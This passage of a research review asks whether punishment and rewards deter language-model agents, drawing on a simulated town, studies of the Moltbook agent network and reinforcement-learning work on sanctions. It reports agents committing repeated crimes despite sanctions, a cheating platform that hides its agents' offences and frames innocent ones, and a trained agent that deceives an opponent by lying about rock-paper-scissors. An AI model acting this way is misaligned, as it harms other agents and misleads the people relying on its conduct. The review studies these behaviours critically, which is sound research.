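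The researchers compared two kinds of proof. With witness proof, a correct report succeeded only some of the time (48.6% for intimidation), at rates taken from police statistics for New South Wales. With record proof, a signed log of every action confirmed every correct report. At first, agents could report crimes only at the police station, and few did. The researchers then ran both versions again and let agents report from anywhere. (Their main proposal is a system that refuses harmful actions before they take effect, and it stopped every crime when they set it to block them all.)

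An agent called Anchor committed most of the crimes. Each row of the table gives the total for five runs, which lasted three game days in the first experiment and two in the second.

| | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine | Reports | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police station only, no enforcement | 152 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Police station only, witness proof | 249 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Police station only, record proof | 251 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
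| Reports from anywhere, witness proof | 126 | 28 | 50 | 21 |
| Reports from anywhere, record proof | 107 | 11 | 39 | 36 |

Sanctions had no visible effect on Anchor, which received 54 of the 57 sanctions in the second experiment. Sanctioned agents typically offended again about one turn later (the median gap was one game hour). The sanctioned agent committed another crime after all but eight sanctions, and seven of those eight came in the last two hours of a run.

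To judge that median, we need to know how soon Anchor would have reoffended without a sanction. It committed 233 crimes in 480 game hours, about one every two hours, so it returned to crime at least as fast as usual. But reports probably clustered in its most active spells, when it would have reoffended quickly with or without a sanction. The witness version allows a better comparison, because a lottery decided which correct reports succeeded. If Anchor behaved the same after successful and failed reports, the sanctions had no effect. Hyland-Wood and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their published logs would allow it.

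When crimes could be reported from anywhere, record proof led to fewer crimes than witness proof in four of five paired runs. The researchers attribute the reduction to the agents other than Anchor. But by their totals, Anchor's crimes fell by 19 and the other agents' by 17. The other agents' drop was much larger in proportion, at 61% compared with 15% for Anchor.

The other nine agents also committed fewer crimes under enforcement in the first experiment. They are very unlikely to have learned this from experience, because the simulation imposed a total of only 11 sanctions across the five runs with record proof. The prompts are a more likely cause. Agents in the record version were told that "a reported crime is always proven", while those in the witness version were told only that it might be. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of certain proof from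 the effect of announcing it.

Criminologists distinguish general deterrence, in which the threat of punishment discourages people who haven't been punished, from specific deterrence, in which punishment discourages the person punished. There is some evidence of general deterrence in the town, but none of specific deterrence.

That evidence comes from a single non-reasoning model, which the researchers chose because Grok agents had been the most violent in an earlier simulation. The runs also varied widely. In the first experiment, one run with record proof had 123 crimes and another had two. The researchers designed the record system they were testing, although they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

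### Whether crime paid

The researchers roughly calculated that the sanctions were too weak to satisfy Becker's condition for deterrence. An offender lost 210 points when a report of intimidation was proven, and agents reported about a third of crimes. The expected loss was therefore about 69 points with record proof and 34 with witness proof, both less than the 80 points gained. An agent that cared only about Influence should have kept offending. With record proof, agents would have had to report at least 38% of crimes to make intimidation unprofitable.

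But raising the reporting rate might not have been enough. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also ran versions in which Influence had no effects, and crime fell in three of six pairs of runs and rose in the other three. If agents weren't offending for the sake of Influence, taking it away was unlikely to stop them.

### Retaliation against those who report

Agents in the town also committed crimes against those who had reported them, 61 in the first experiment and 32 in the second. Hyland-Wood and colleagues treat this as retaliation and as a drawback of any system that relies on reports.

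The numbers don't clearly show that offenders singled out reporters. In each version, crimes against reporters made up between 10% and 14% of all crimes. An offender that chose victims at random would pick each of the nine other agents 11% of the time. Victims also filed many of the reports, so an agent that Anchor already targeted often would be likely both to report Anchor and to be attacked again. We would need to know whether Anchor attacked agents more often after they reported it than before.

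A later experiment tested how agents responded to unjust sanctions. The researchers split the agents among three organisations and had the one that ran the platform cheat. It hid its own agents' crimes and got innocent agents of the other two organisations sanctioned 55 times. Those two organisations' agents tried to commit five crimes against the cheating organisation's agents, compared with six when the platform was honest. The prompt had told them that the system would refuse such actions, so they had little reason to try. However, none of them proposed removing the offenders from the town, which they could have done.

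The agents kept filing complaints, three on the first day and 24 on the second, although none succeeded. An agent that reports crimes to deter them should eventually try something else when reporting achieves nothing. These agents may have trusted their own experience less than the prompt, which assured them that the record would prove any reported crime.

### Threats in single decisions

Agents look much easier to deter when researchers describe a punishment and ask for one decision. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) created 10,000 agents with profiles listing traits such as age, income, education and drug use. Each agent had an opportunity for theft, assault or paid sex and chose from two legal options and one illegal one. The researchers varied the punishment described in the profile across six levels, from "people rarely get in trouble for it" to years in prison.

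When Qwen2.5-72B played people from one developed country and had no information about punishment, 1.2% of agents chose theft and 0.3% chose assault. Crime rose sharply when the profile ruled out consequences and fell as the described punishment became harsher. At the fourth level, "serious consequences likely", no agent committed any of the three crimes.

Deterrence predicts a change in this direction, but the response is suspiciously complete. Real countries impose serious penalties for assault and still have assaults. The agents may have taken the sentence about serious consequences partly as a hint about which answer was acceptable. The descriptions also changed both the likelihood and the severity of punishment, so we can't tell which mattered. Because each agent decided only once, none was punished. The experiment therefore tested general deterrence, the only kind that worked in the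 simulated town.

Wang and colleagues also ran a longer simulation, using a DeepSeek model, in which a company tried to maximise its profit at the expense of three workers. When new laws raised the fines for one form of exploitation, the company switched to another that the law didn't yet cover. In a version with corrupt courts, where rulings and laws that favoured the workers had a 70% chance of being reversed, the company exploited them more aggressively from the start. Both responses are consistent with an agent that weighs expected losses against gains. The switch also shows that a fine can lead an agent to commit a different offence without making it less inclined to offend.

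### Goals that outweigh a sanction

The company and Anchor responded differently partly because their instructions gave them different goals. A fine reduces profit, which the company was trying to maximise. Anchor had instructions in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict" through "physical confrontations", and losing Influence doesn't hinder that.

We can add this to Becker's condition. Let $v$ be what an offence is worth to the agent's goal, $f$ the size of the penalty, $p$ the probability of receiving it, and $w$ how much each lost unit matters to the goal. Punishment then deters when

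$$p \times w \times f > v$$

$w$ is large for the company but zero for an agent that cares only about conflict, so no fine is big enough to deter that agent. $w$ can even be negative if the sanction serves the agent's goal. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict, so being reported may have been closer to a reward than a punishment. Its crimes rose from 152 to about 250 when the researchers introduced enforcement, although runs varied so much that this could be chance.

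People, like Schelling's burglars who steal for fun, can also have goals that outweigh a punishment. But they usually also want to avoid pain, poverty and prison. A language-model agent may have no such concerns unless its training or prompt supplies them. This is why Hyland-Wood and colleagues suggest that deterring agents may depend more on the goals someone gives them than on what happens to them.

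### Memory and possessions

A fine can hurt a person for months, but it can affect a language-model agent's later decision only if some trace of it appears in the text the agent reads before deciding. A sanction that leaves no such trace resembles the hidden punishments in Crockett and colleagues' trust game, except that the agent was told of the sanction and no longer has a record of it, whereas offenders in the game never learned they had been punished.

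Forgetting probably doesn't explain Anchor's behaviour. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, agents in the town could read about their sanctions, and Anchor's reasoning mentioned being reported.

The threat of losing money is unlikely to control an agent that doesn't reliably spend it to stay alive. Agents in the town needed credits to recharge their energy, and they died if it stayed at zero for ten game hours. In the researchers' first study, some agents kept working but stopped recharging, and died with credits unspent. The researchers later added warnings and an automatic recharge to prevent these deaths.

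These results suggest that punishment can deter an agent under the following conditions:

- The agent reads about the threat, or about an earlier sanction, before it decides what to do.
- The sanction takes away something that the agent's goal makes valuable, and the expected loss is greater than what the offence gains.
- The agent expects to avoid the sanction by behaving well.
- The agent will still be active when the loss takes effect.

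A sanction can also work through the person or company that runs the agent. Operators have money and reputations to lose, and they can rewrite a profile that keeps getting their agent sanctioned. They are also already subject to courts and contracts, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out. But such a response would show that the operator understands deterrence, not that the agent does.

### Criticism on a live network

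Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026. Its agents post, comment and vote in topical communities, as people do on Reddit. Many run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that carries out tasks on its owner's computer. Researchers have looked there for norm enforcement outside the laboratory, but the sanctions are mostly critical replies and downvotes. The sender gives up almost nothing to use them, and the target loses little.

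In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) studied 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They counted a post as an instruction if it contained words such as "run", "must" or "how to", and 18.4% of posts did. They counted a comment as norm enforcement if it contained cautionary language such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this". Most comments were neither enforcement nor endorsement. Enforcement was rarer than endorsement overall, but it made up a larger share of replies to instructions than of replies to other posts.

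Manik and Wang interpret this as selective social regulation without human oversight. A simpler explanation is that posts with instructions are more often about software, where risk is a common topic. With a word list, a discussion of unsafe code can also be miscounted as a rebuke. The study doesn't show whether the criticised agents changed their behaviour, so we can't tell from it whether the warnings deterred anyone.

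In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found clearer complaints about a broken norm. In February 2026, agents flooded Moltbook with automated posts that created tokens of a home-made currency. Of the 886 posts that discussed the flood in communities meant for other subjects, 305 complained about it, some in communities that the spam hadn't reached. But agents made almost 600,000 token posts, nearly 2,000 for each complaint, and Feng and colleagues don't report whether any spammer stopped because of a complaint.

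Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) are much more sceptical. *Form Without Function* analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days and found "no evidence of agents enforcing community norms". Downvotes made up only 0.6% of votes on posts (19,340, against 3.16 million upvotes), compared with the usual 10–20% on Reddit. The ten authors who produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content received 368 upvotes for every downvote.

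Given the complaints about token spam, "no evidence" is too strong. The findings are compatible if agents sometimes object in words but almost never use the one tool that lowers another agent's score. This pattern resembles the low punish-to-reward ratios in the public goods experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. But Moltbook's instructions offer a more ordinary explanation for the pattern there. Agents regularly fetch a checklist and carry out its steps, which didn't include voting for most of the period.

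### Whether criticised agents respond

*Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared what happened after a challenge, such as a request for a source, in five Moltbook communities and five similar ones on Reddit. The challenged author returned to the discussion in 40.9% of cases on Reddit and 1.2% on Moltbook. Agents also almost never returned after replies that didn't challenge them, so their silence probably wasn't a reaction to criticism.

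Most sanctioned agents may never have seen the criticism. Zhang and colleagues tested whether seeing it makes a difference by showing or hiding it in 48,000 trials with four models. GPT-5.4 produced a clarification, apology or other sign of repair in 40.9% of cases when it saw the criticism and 7.8% when it saw no comment. When it saw a comment on the same topic that didn't disagree, the rate was 7.3%, so the model was responding to the disagreement and not just to having more text. All four models responded more when they could see the criticism, although the size of the effect varied widely.

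This is better evidence that agents can respond to social disapproval than anything from Moltbook itself. It doesn't show deterrence, because an agent that apologises may be correcting a mistake or being polite, and the trials didn't test whether it would repeat the offence.

Some agents may also stay silent because their owners want them to. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), a study of how configuration affects agents on Moltbook, includes a cautious profile that tells the agent to disengage if another agent challenges it. An operator can use a one-line instruction like this to rule out both retaliation and reform.

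Retaliation seems uncommon on Moltbook. Feng and colleagues found that most hostile comments received no reply, and most of the replies were neutral. However, after a hostile first comment, 25.9% of later comments were hostile, compared with 11.1% otherwise. Some of those may have been retaliation, but a provocative subject could also have drawn hostility from everyone.

Moltbook's agents have little reason to protect their reputations. Among agents with at least five recorded actions, 92.7% had gone quiet more than two days before Zerhoudi and colleagues stopped collecting data. In repeated-game terms, the continuation probability was low, so most agents would have few later interactions for a bad reputation to affect.

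### What observation can establish

Observation can show how often agents criticise one another and whether the targets reply, but it can't easily show why they do it. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and reports that people got around the checks meant to keep humans out. A warning on Moltbook might therefore come from a model's own tendencies, an owner's instructions or a person posing as an agent.

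A simple before-and-after comparison can overstate a rule's effect. When Moltbook told agents not to promote cryptocurrency in its largest community, such posts fell by 83%. But other posts fell too, so cryptocurrency's share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%.

The studies of upvotes disagree for a similar reason. Feng and colleagues concluded that agents respond strongly to social rewards, because the most popular agents made about 60% of their posts after their highest-scoring one. Less popular agents made around 35% of theirs afterwards. The share would be about half if the highest-scoring post came at a random point in an agent's history. Agents that keep posting for longer have more time to become popular, so the pattern among popular agents need not be a response to reward.

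*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether each agent's next ten posts moved towards the content of its high-scoring posts and away from that of its low-scoring ones. The shift was no larger than the one measured after randomly shuffling the scores, which suggests that votes didn't shape what agents wrote. But downvotes were so rare that a low score usually meant only a lack of upvotes, so the result isn't evidence that agents would ignore punishment.

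Researchers could learn more from an experiment on the live network. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Muchnik and colleagues, who added votes at random to comments on a human website and measured what other users did next. Researchers could randomly assign downvotes or critical replies to Moltbook posts, confirm that the agents that wrote the posts had read this feedback, and compare how often those agents repeated the behaviour. If researchers also told some of the agents that they would lose the right to post after another offence, the experiment could separate the effect of criticism from the effect of a threat.

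## Agents trained to reward and punish

In most of the experiments so far, the models did not change during play, so a sanction could affect an agent only through the text in its prompt. Training changes the model itself and can leave an agent with a habit of punishing, or of avoiding punishment, even if the agent has no record of the events that produced it.

### Learning from points

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives points that measure how well it is doing. Researchers call these points rewards, but in this report a reward is something one agent gives another. After each game, an algorithm makes actions more likely if they led to more points than expected, and less likely if they led to fewer.

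Suppose other agents fine anyone who picks fruit from a nearly bare tree. Picking that fruit now earns an agent fewer points, so the training algorithm makes the agent do it less often. This is specific deterrence, which was missing from the simulated town, but the agent doesn't have to represent the fine or who imposed it.

Learning to impose the fine is harder. An agent that fines another loses points immediately and benefits only once the offender has learned to behave, perhaps many games later. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with points from the same game, so researchers have usually given their agents some help. The kind of help affects whether we can call the result deterrence.

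### Agents that learn to pay

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) used a game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, one agent has to give up a point to pull a lever so that the other can leave through a door and earn 10. Agents trained only on their own points never solved it. Adding an ordinary action that let them give the other agent points helped only in some runs.

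The researchers' solution was to give each agent a second neural network that sets payments for what other agents do. The agents play a game, update their behaviour using the points and payments they received, and play again. Each payer then adjusts its payments to raise its own points in the second game, minus what it paid out in the first. If $\eta$ stands for the payment settings, $\hat\theta$ for the recipient's behaviour after its update and $J$ for the payer's points in the second game, the adjustment follows

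$$\frac{dJ}{d\eta} = \frac{d\hat\theta}{d\eta} \times \frac{dJ}{d\hat\theta}$$

The first factor is how the payment affects what the recipient learns, and the second is how that learning affects the payer. Anyone who sanctions to influence behaviour has to estimate both. Here the algorithm does so during training, and the finished network only takes the situation as input and outputs a payment.

Pairs of these agents scored close to the maximum of 9 points. Their payments were contingent on pulling the lever, and the agent that ended up pulling it received almost nothing for doing anything else.

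In a harder game called Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. One agent specialised in cleaning, while the other picked apples and rewarded it for cleaning. Yang and colleagues sometimes tested the rewarding agent with scripted partners. During the first 35,000 games of training, it gave much larger rewards for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 games, it rewarded misses too. The researchers suggest that it had forgotten the difference because its training partner no longer missed. An agent that worked out what each reward would achieve wouldn't reward misses, however rarely it saw one.

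### Agents that punish out of envy

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a motive to punish. In their Harvest game, five agents share an orchard where apples regrow faster if more apples remain nearby, and never regrow in an area that the agents have stripped bare. An agent can spend one point to fine another 50. Ordinary agents overharvested. The researchers then changed what the agents learned to maximise, using a model of fairness from economics:

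$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's own points, $\alpha$ is how much it minds having less than others, and $\beta$ is how much it minds having more. Hughes and colleagues loosely compare these to envy and guilt. (In the games, the agent gets its own points as they come, but the comparisons with others use running totals in which older points gradually fade.)

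In a group of five agents, one envious agent fined overharvesters often enough to keep the orchard productive, although the group lost a huge number of points to fines. Envy didn't help in the Cleanup game, where punishing an idle agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive. Guilt helped there, but only if a large share of the group had it.

The envious agents' fines deterred overharvesting, but the agents had a reason to impose them even without that effect. The best results came with $\alpha = 5$, so in a group of five, an envious agent's reward falls by 1.25 for each point by which another agent is ahead. If one agent is ten points ahead, an envious agent can give up one point to fine it and remove a penalty of 12.5, so it benefits immediately even if the offender learns nothing.

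Another of the researchers' games supports this interpretation. Two agents were in separate rooms, and one started with twice as many apples. The agent with fewer apples could press a button that removed whatever its neighbour hadn't yet collected. Envious agents pressed it, although they gained no apples and the neighbour had done nothing wrong. The same envy had protected the orchard in Harvest, but here it only destroyed apples.

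When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy signal in Harvest, effective policing didn't develop. An agent that could foresee the damage from overharvesting wouldn't depend on the timing of that signal.

### Agents that learn what the group punishes

Agents can also learn to punish harmless acts. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied agents that foraged for berries, some of them poisonous. The poison acted after a delay, which made it hard to learn which berries to avoid. A taboo on eating the poisonous berry helped, because punishment came sooner than the illness. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, made agents learn to enforce and obey taboos faster and more stably. An agent that punished only to prevent harm would not enforce this second taboo. A later article on this work, *Spurious normativity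 enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, concludes that pointless rules can help agents learn to enforce and comply with norms. The extra rules presumably give agents more practice.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built conformity into their agents. Each agent learned from a public record of punishments to predict what the group would punish. It received a bonus for punishing when the group would, and a penalty twice as large for punishing when the group wouldn't. These agents resemble the newcomers in Gürerk's experiment, who started punishing as soon as they joined a community where others did.

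In one game, agents did best if they all planted the same colour of berry, but half preferred red and half green. Conforming agents settled on one colour more often than ordinary agents and earned more. They didn't punish more overall, so the improvement came from whom they punished. Some groups settled on blue, which nobody preferred, because early chance patterns of planting and punishment reinforced themselves.

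Partway through training, Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop the agents from updating their predictions. When the predictions kept changing, the group's earnings in a second game rose early and then fell. One explanation they offer is that agents forget how to judge an offence once nobody commits it, which lets the offence return. Another is that agents kept punishing cooperators by accident and then learned from those accidents. If the first explanation is right, successful punishment removes the examples agents need to learn whom to punish, much as the agent giving rewards in Cleanup forgot what counted as a miss.

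Agents can learn norms without sanctions. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents inferred explicit rules by watching others and followed those rules. The paper suggests that more sophisticated agents might plan to sanction violators, but its experiments didn't test this.

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, combined punishment with reputations and a choice of partners. They let agents punish cooperators as well as defectors, which many earlier studies had ruled out. Third-party punishment eventually led to more cooperation than direct punishment, in which agents punish their own partners. Using both produced the most cooperation in the fewest games, but direct punishment alone left the population with the most points.

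Reputation gives agents another reason to punish. If punishing a defector attracts better partners, that benefit can make up for what the punisher loses, even if the defector never changes its behavior. This would reduce second-order free riding, but it also means that when an agent in such a population learns to punish, this isn't evidence that it has learned to deter.

### Training language models to reciprocate

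Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, first trained several language models to maximise their own points in three two-player games. All of them became greedy. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they had started out more cooperative, but ordinary training removed that tendency.

The researchers then used a method called Advantage Alignment. Let $A^1_t$ be how much better than expected the agent's action at time $t$ turned out for the agent, and $A^2_t$ how much better it turned out for the opponent. Ordinary training strengthens an action in proportion to $A^1_t$. Advantage Alignment uses

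$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k$$

where $\gamma$ gives less weight to moments further apart and $\beta$ (unrelated to the guilt parameter above) sets the strength of the added term. The sum measures how well things have gone for the agent recently. If they have gone badly, it is negative, and training favours actions that hurt the opponent. If they have gone well, training favours actions that help the opponent.

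In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, players exchange messages and then divide coins that are worth ten times as much to one of them. The table shows average points per round.

| Player | Opponent | Player's points | Opponent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reciprocal | Reciprocal | 41.6 | 41.6 |
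| Reciprocal | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocal | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

A greedy opponent earned slightly more than a cooperative one when facing a cooperative player (50.6 vs. 49.9), but about seven points less when facing a reciprocal player (30.0 vs. 37.1). The reciprocal agents therefore made greed unprofitable, though they also took some advantage of opponents that always cooperated.

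A new model trained to maximise its own points against a fixed reciprocal agent learned to cooperate. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, a learner began to profit at that model's expense after about 50 training steps. The game uses rock-paper-scissors to decide which player values the coins more, and the learner sometimes gained by claiming that scissors beat rock.

The method isn't reliable yet. Two of eight training runs ended with greedy agents, and an attempt with a model from outside the Qwen2.5 family failed. The agents also punished by withdrawing cooperation, which leaves the punisher better off in that round against a greedy opponent, so we don't know whether they would use a separate punishment that left them worse off.

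Piche and colleagues also tried telling an untrained model to use a strategy like tit-for-tat. It did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma but didn't achieve robust cooperation in the other two games. The model may have learned this well-known strategy without being able to apply the idea elsewhere, but it was also small, and the other games were harder.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that agents learned to sway other players' votes when training explicitly rewarded them for it. This fits the finding by Yang and colleagues that agents need help to learn about their influence on others. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) presents another way to train reciprocity. It limits the method to two players because a defection then has only one possible culprit, so it is clear whom to punish. Neither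 study trained agents to choose between rewards and punishments in a larger group.

### Whether safety training explains the preference for rewards

Models might prefer rewards because post-training teaches them to be helpful and harmless, and rewarding another agent looks helpful while punishing it looks harmful. Li and colleagues' survey results make this explanation plausible.

Harmlessness training can't be the whole explanation. The models tested by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had all gone through post-training, yet some punished far more than others. Some of the same models also readily punished strangers in one-off games. To explain these differences, harmlessness training would have to discourage punishment much more in some models and settings than in others.

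A direct test would have the base and post-trained versions of a model play the same game, with both reward and punishment available. Nobody seems to have published one. The closest study, *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), compared three training stages of seven small open models in seven games without sanctions. Copies of each model played together for 200 rounds. The first two rows show how often agents contributed in a public goods game, grouped by how much of each contributed unit the contributor got back. These agents could see up to 40 past rounds.

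| | Base model | After training on example answers | After further training on preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions, 0.8 returned | 59.8% | 43.2% | 42.2% |
| Contributions, 0.4 returned | 57.2% | 33.7% | 31.4% |
| Change in cooperation across six games when visible history grows from 2 to 40 rounds | −1.2 points | −8.1 points | −10.9 points |

Post-training evidently doesn't make these models kinder in every setting. In a single decision about the public good, the fully trained models contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than those trained only on example answers. In repeated play with the longer history, they contributed slightly less often, a reversal that a study of single decisions would have missed.

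Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger drop with a longer history might come from retaliation, with agents withdrawing cooperation after a defection and then failing to resume it. If so, post-training didn't remove the tendency to punish by withholding cooperation. The base models are a slightly odd comparison, though, because their contributions hardly changed when contributing became much more expensive. Their higher cooperation may partly reflect insensitivity to the payoffs.

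Post-training doesn't seem to erase the link between punishment and cooperation. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), models judged the reputations of people who did or didn't help others. When the prompt asked them to maximise cooperation, every model tested moved towards a norm that condemns defectors and spares cooperators. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no such goal. Adding one to the prompt might show whether the agents avoid punishment because they are reluctant to use it or because nobody has asked them to raise contributions.

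Researchers could test the role of training by putting the three training stages of each model in *Coopshift* into a game that has a scripted free rider and allows both reward and punishment. If tuning reduces punishment of the free rider, that would support the harmlessness explanation. If tuning increases rewards to everybody, including the free rider, a general habit of helpfulness is the more likely explanation. If the base model already prefers rewards, the preference probably comes from the original training text.

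### Telling a habit from a reason

Changing the wording or the consequences of a choice tends to reveal whether a model is acting out of habit. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports that three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters always cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma when asked for an immediate choice between "Cooperate" and "Defect". They still did so when the game's name was removed or the payoffs were rescaled. They no longer always cooperated when neutral labels replaced those two words, which shows that they were responding to the words more than to the incentives.

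Yet one of them, Llama-3-70B, almost always defected when it first reasoned step by step. The prompt mentioned that mutual defection was the equilibrium, which may have helped. A model can therefore have both a habit and some ability to reason about incentives, and small changes in the prompt may determine which one controls its choice.

*Coopshift* contains a similar clue. It told models either that a round was the last or that there was a 99% chance of another. In the public goods game, average contributions were almost the same (73.7% and 73.2%). In a game about sharing a resource, the prospect of another round increased restraint by 6 points in base models and 25 points in fully trained ones. Players in both games have a short-term reason not to cooperate, but others can respond in any later round, so a model that reasoned about those responses should have adjusted its behavior in both.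 The resource game may simply have triggered learned advice about sustainability.

A habit of punishing wouldn't make agents very different from people. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that much human enforcement is simple: people are friendly when behaviour is familiar, because it feels good, and unfriendly when it is unfamiliar, because it feels bad. Agents that punish out of habit can still deter others, as the reciprocal agents trained by Piche and colleagues did.

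To find out whether such an agent also responds to consequences, researchers could stop its training and pair it with an opponent whose moves are fixed in advance. In half of the games, they could tell the agent that the moves are fixed. If it retaliated just as often when it knew the opponent couldn't respond, even when retaliating lowered its score, it would be following a habit.

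## Whether cooperation lasts when populations change

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubted that cooperation built on rewards would last. Their games couldn't settle the question, because each group consisted of seven copies of one model that stayed together for 15 rounds. Deployed agents may meet newcomers, their owners may replace them with agents that earn more, and platform operators may change the rules.

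We can call cooperation stable if it survives three kinds of change. The first is the arrival of defectors. The second is selection, in which players with higher payoffs gain imitators or replace the rest. The third is the removal of rewards and punishments. A group's cooperation can survive one of these changes but not another.

### Deterring a free rider and outearning one

Deterrence works if a player would earn less by free riding than by contributing. Selection depends on how different players' earnings compare, so free riding spreads if free riders earn more than the contributors around them.

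This difference matters a lot for rewards. Suppose six contributors in the seven-player game meet a newcomer who contributes nothing and gives no rewards. The table shows what each player earns in one round, including the 20 sanctioning tokens.

| What each contributor does | Free rider earns | Each contributor earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4 | 47.4 |
| Gives three reward tokens to everybody | 85.4 | 44.4 |
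| Gives three reward tokens to each other contributor | 67.4 | 47.4 |
| The same, if a reward token added three tokens | 67.4 | 77.4 |
| Spends two tokens on punishing the free rider | 31.4 | 45.4 |

Contingent rewards would deter a newcomer that thought ahead from free riding, because it could earn 70 tokens by contributing and collecting 18 in rewards. But the rewards that contributors give one another cancel out, so a free rider still finishes 20 tokens ahead of them, as it would without any rewards or punishment. Agents that copy the highest earner would therefore copy the free rider. Punishment can put the free rider behind the contributors, but this takes eight tokens in total, compared with the six that are enough to deter.

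The worry that cooperation is fragile is justified for rewards that only transfer tokens. It doesn't apply to rewards worth sufficiently more than they cost, because contributors who exchange them gain something that free riders don't, although rewarding everybody is worse than doing nothing.

The table covers only one round. If the contributors stop contributing, the free rider will earn less in later rounds, and groups without a free rider may do better overall.

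### Generations of donors

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) was an early test of selection among language models. Twelve copies of a model each started with 10 units of a resource and played 12 rounds in random pairs. In each pair, one agent (the donor) could give up some of its units, and the other (the recipient) received twice that amount. No two agents met twice in a game, so a donor couldn't expect the recipient to repay it. But donors could see what the recipient had given in the previous round, and had similar information about earlier donors in the chain.

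The six agents with the most resources survived into the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, wrote strategies of their own and joined them. Each run lasted ten generations.

Cooperation increased over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not with GPT-4o, and not reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Even with Claude, it increased in only three of five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 50% to 54% of its resources in those three runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs a minimum level of initial generosity, though five runs are too few to establish that.

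A donation in this game works much like a contingent reward, because donors can give more to those who have been generous. One tenth-generation Claude agent based its gifts mainly on the recipient's last donation and used a less generous rule for anyone who had given less than 24%.

In another version, donors could also give up some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Average resources rose for Claude, fell substantially for Gemini and changed little for GPT-4o. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%.

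Five runs contain about 7,200 encounters, so Claude agents punished only about four times in all. So few punishments can hardly have produced the improvement directly, but the threat of punishment might have, because the prompt warned agents that others could punish them. Chance is also a plausible explanation, given how much Claude's results varied between runs.

Vallinder and Hughes explain from earlier theory how generosity can undermine itself. Suppose donors help only those who have helped others. If a gift costs $c$ and is worth $b$, and donors know the recipient's record with probability $q$, this rule keeps out free riders when

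$$q \times b > c$$

When gifts double in value, donors need to know a recipient's record more than half the time for cooperation to last. As long as there are no free riders, agents who give to everybody earn as much as the choosier donors, so they can become common by chance, and a free rider who arrives after that will prosper.

Plain cooperators can replace punishers in the same way in the model by Nguyen and colleagues. These results concern simple strategies, but Warnakulasuriya and colleagues found that language-model agents that imitated one another reproduced the cooperation dynamics of mathematical models.

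Under a simple reputation rule, a donor that refuses to give to a free rider keeps its units but damages its own reputation, so it is worse off for enforcing the norm. More complex norms avoid this problem by letting a donor refuse someone with a bad reputation without losing its own good one.

### Six models and four mechanisms

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of sustaining cooperation among newer models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning, and told each agent to maximise its own points. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other.

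The researchers added one of four mechanisms to each game:

- With repetition, the same players met again and again. The prompt gave an 80% chance of another round.
- With reputation, partners changed every round, but players saw what their new partner had done before. In a fuller version, they also saw how earlier partners had behaved towards others.
- With mediation, players could let a mediator choose their move, and everyone knew its rules in advance.
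- With contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

Agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. The scores below are average payoffs across the four games, on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
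| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
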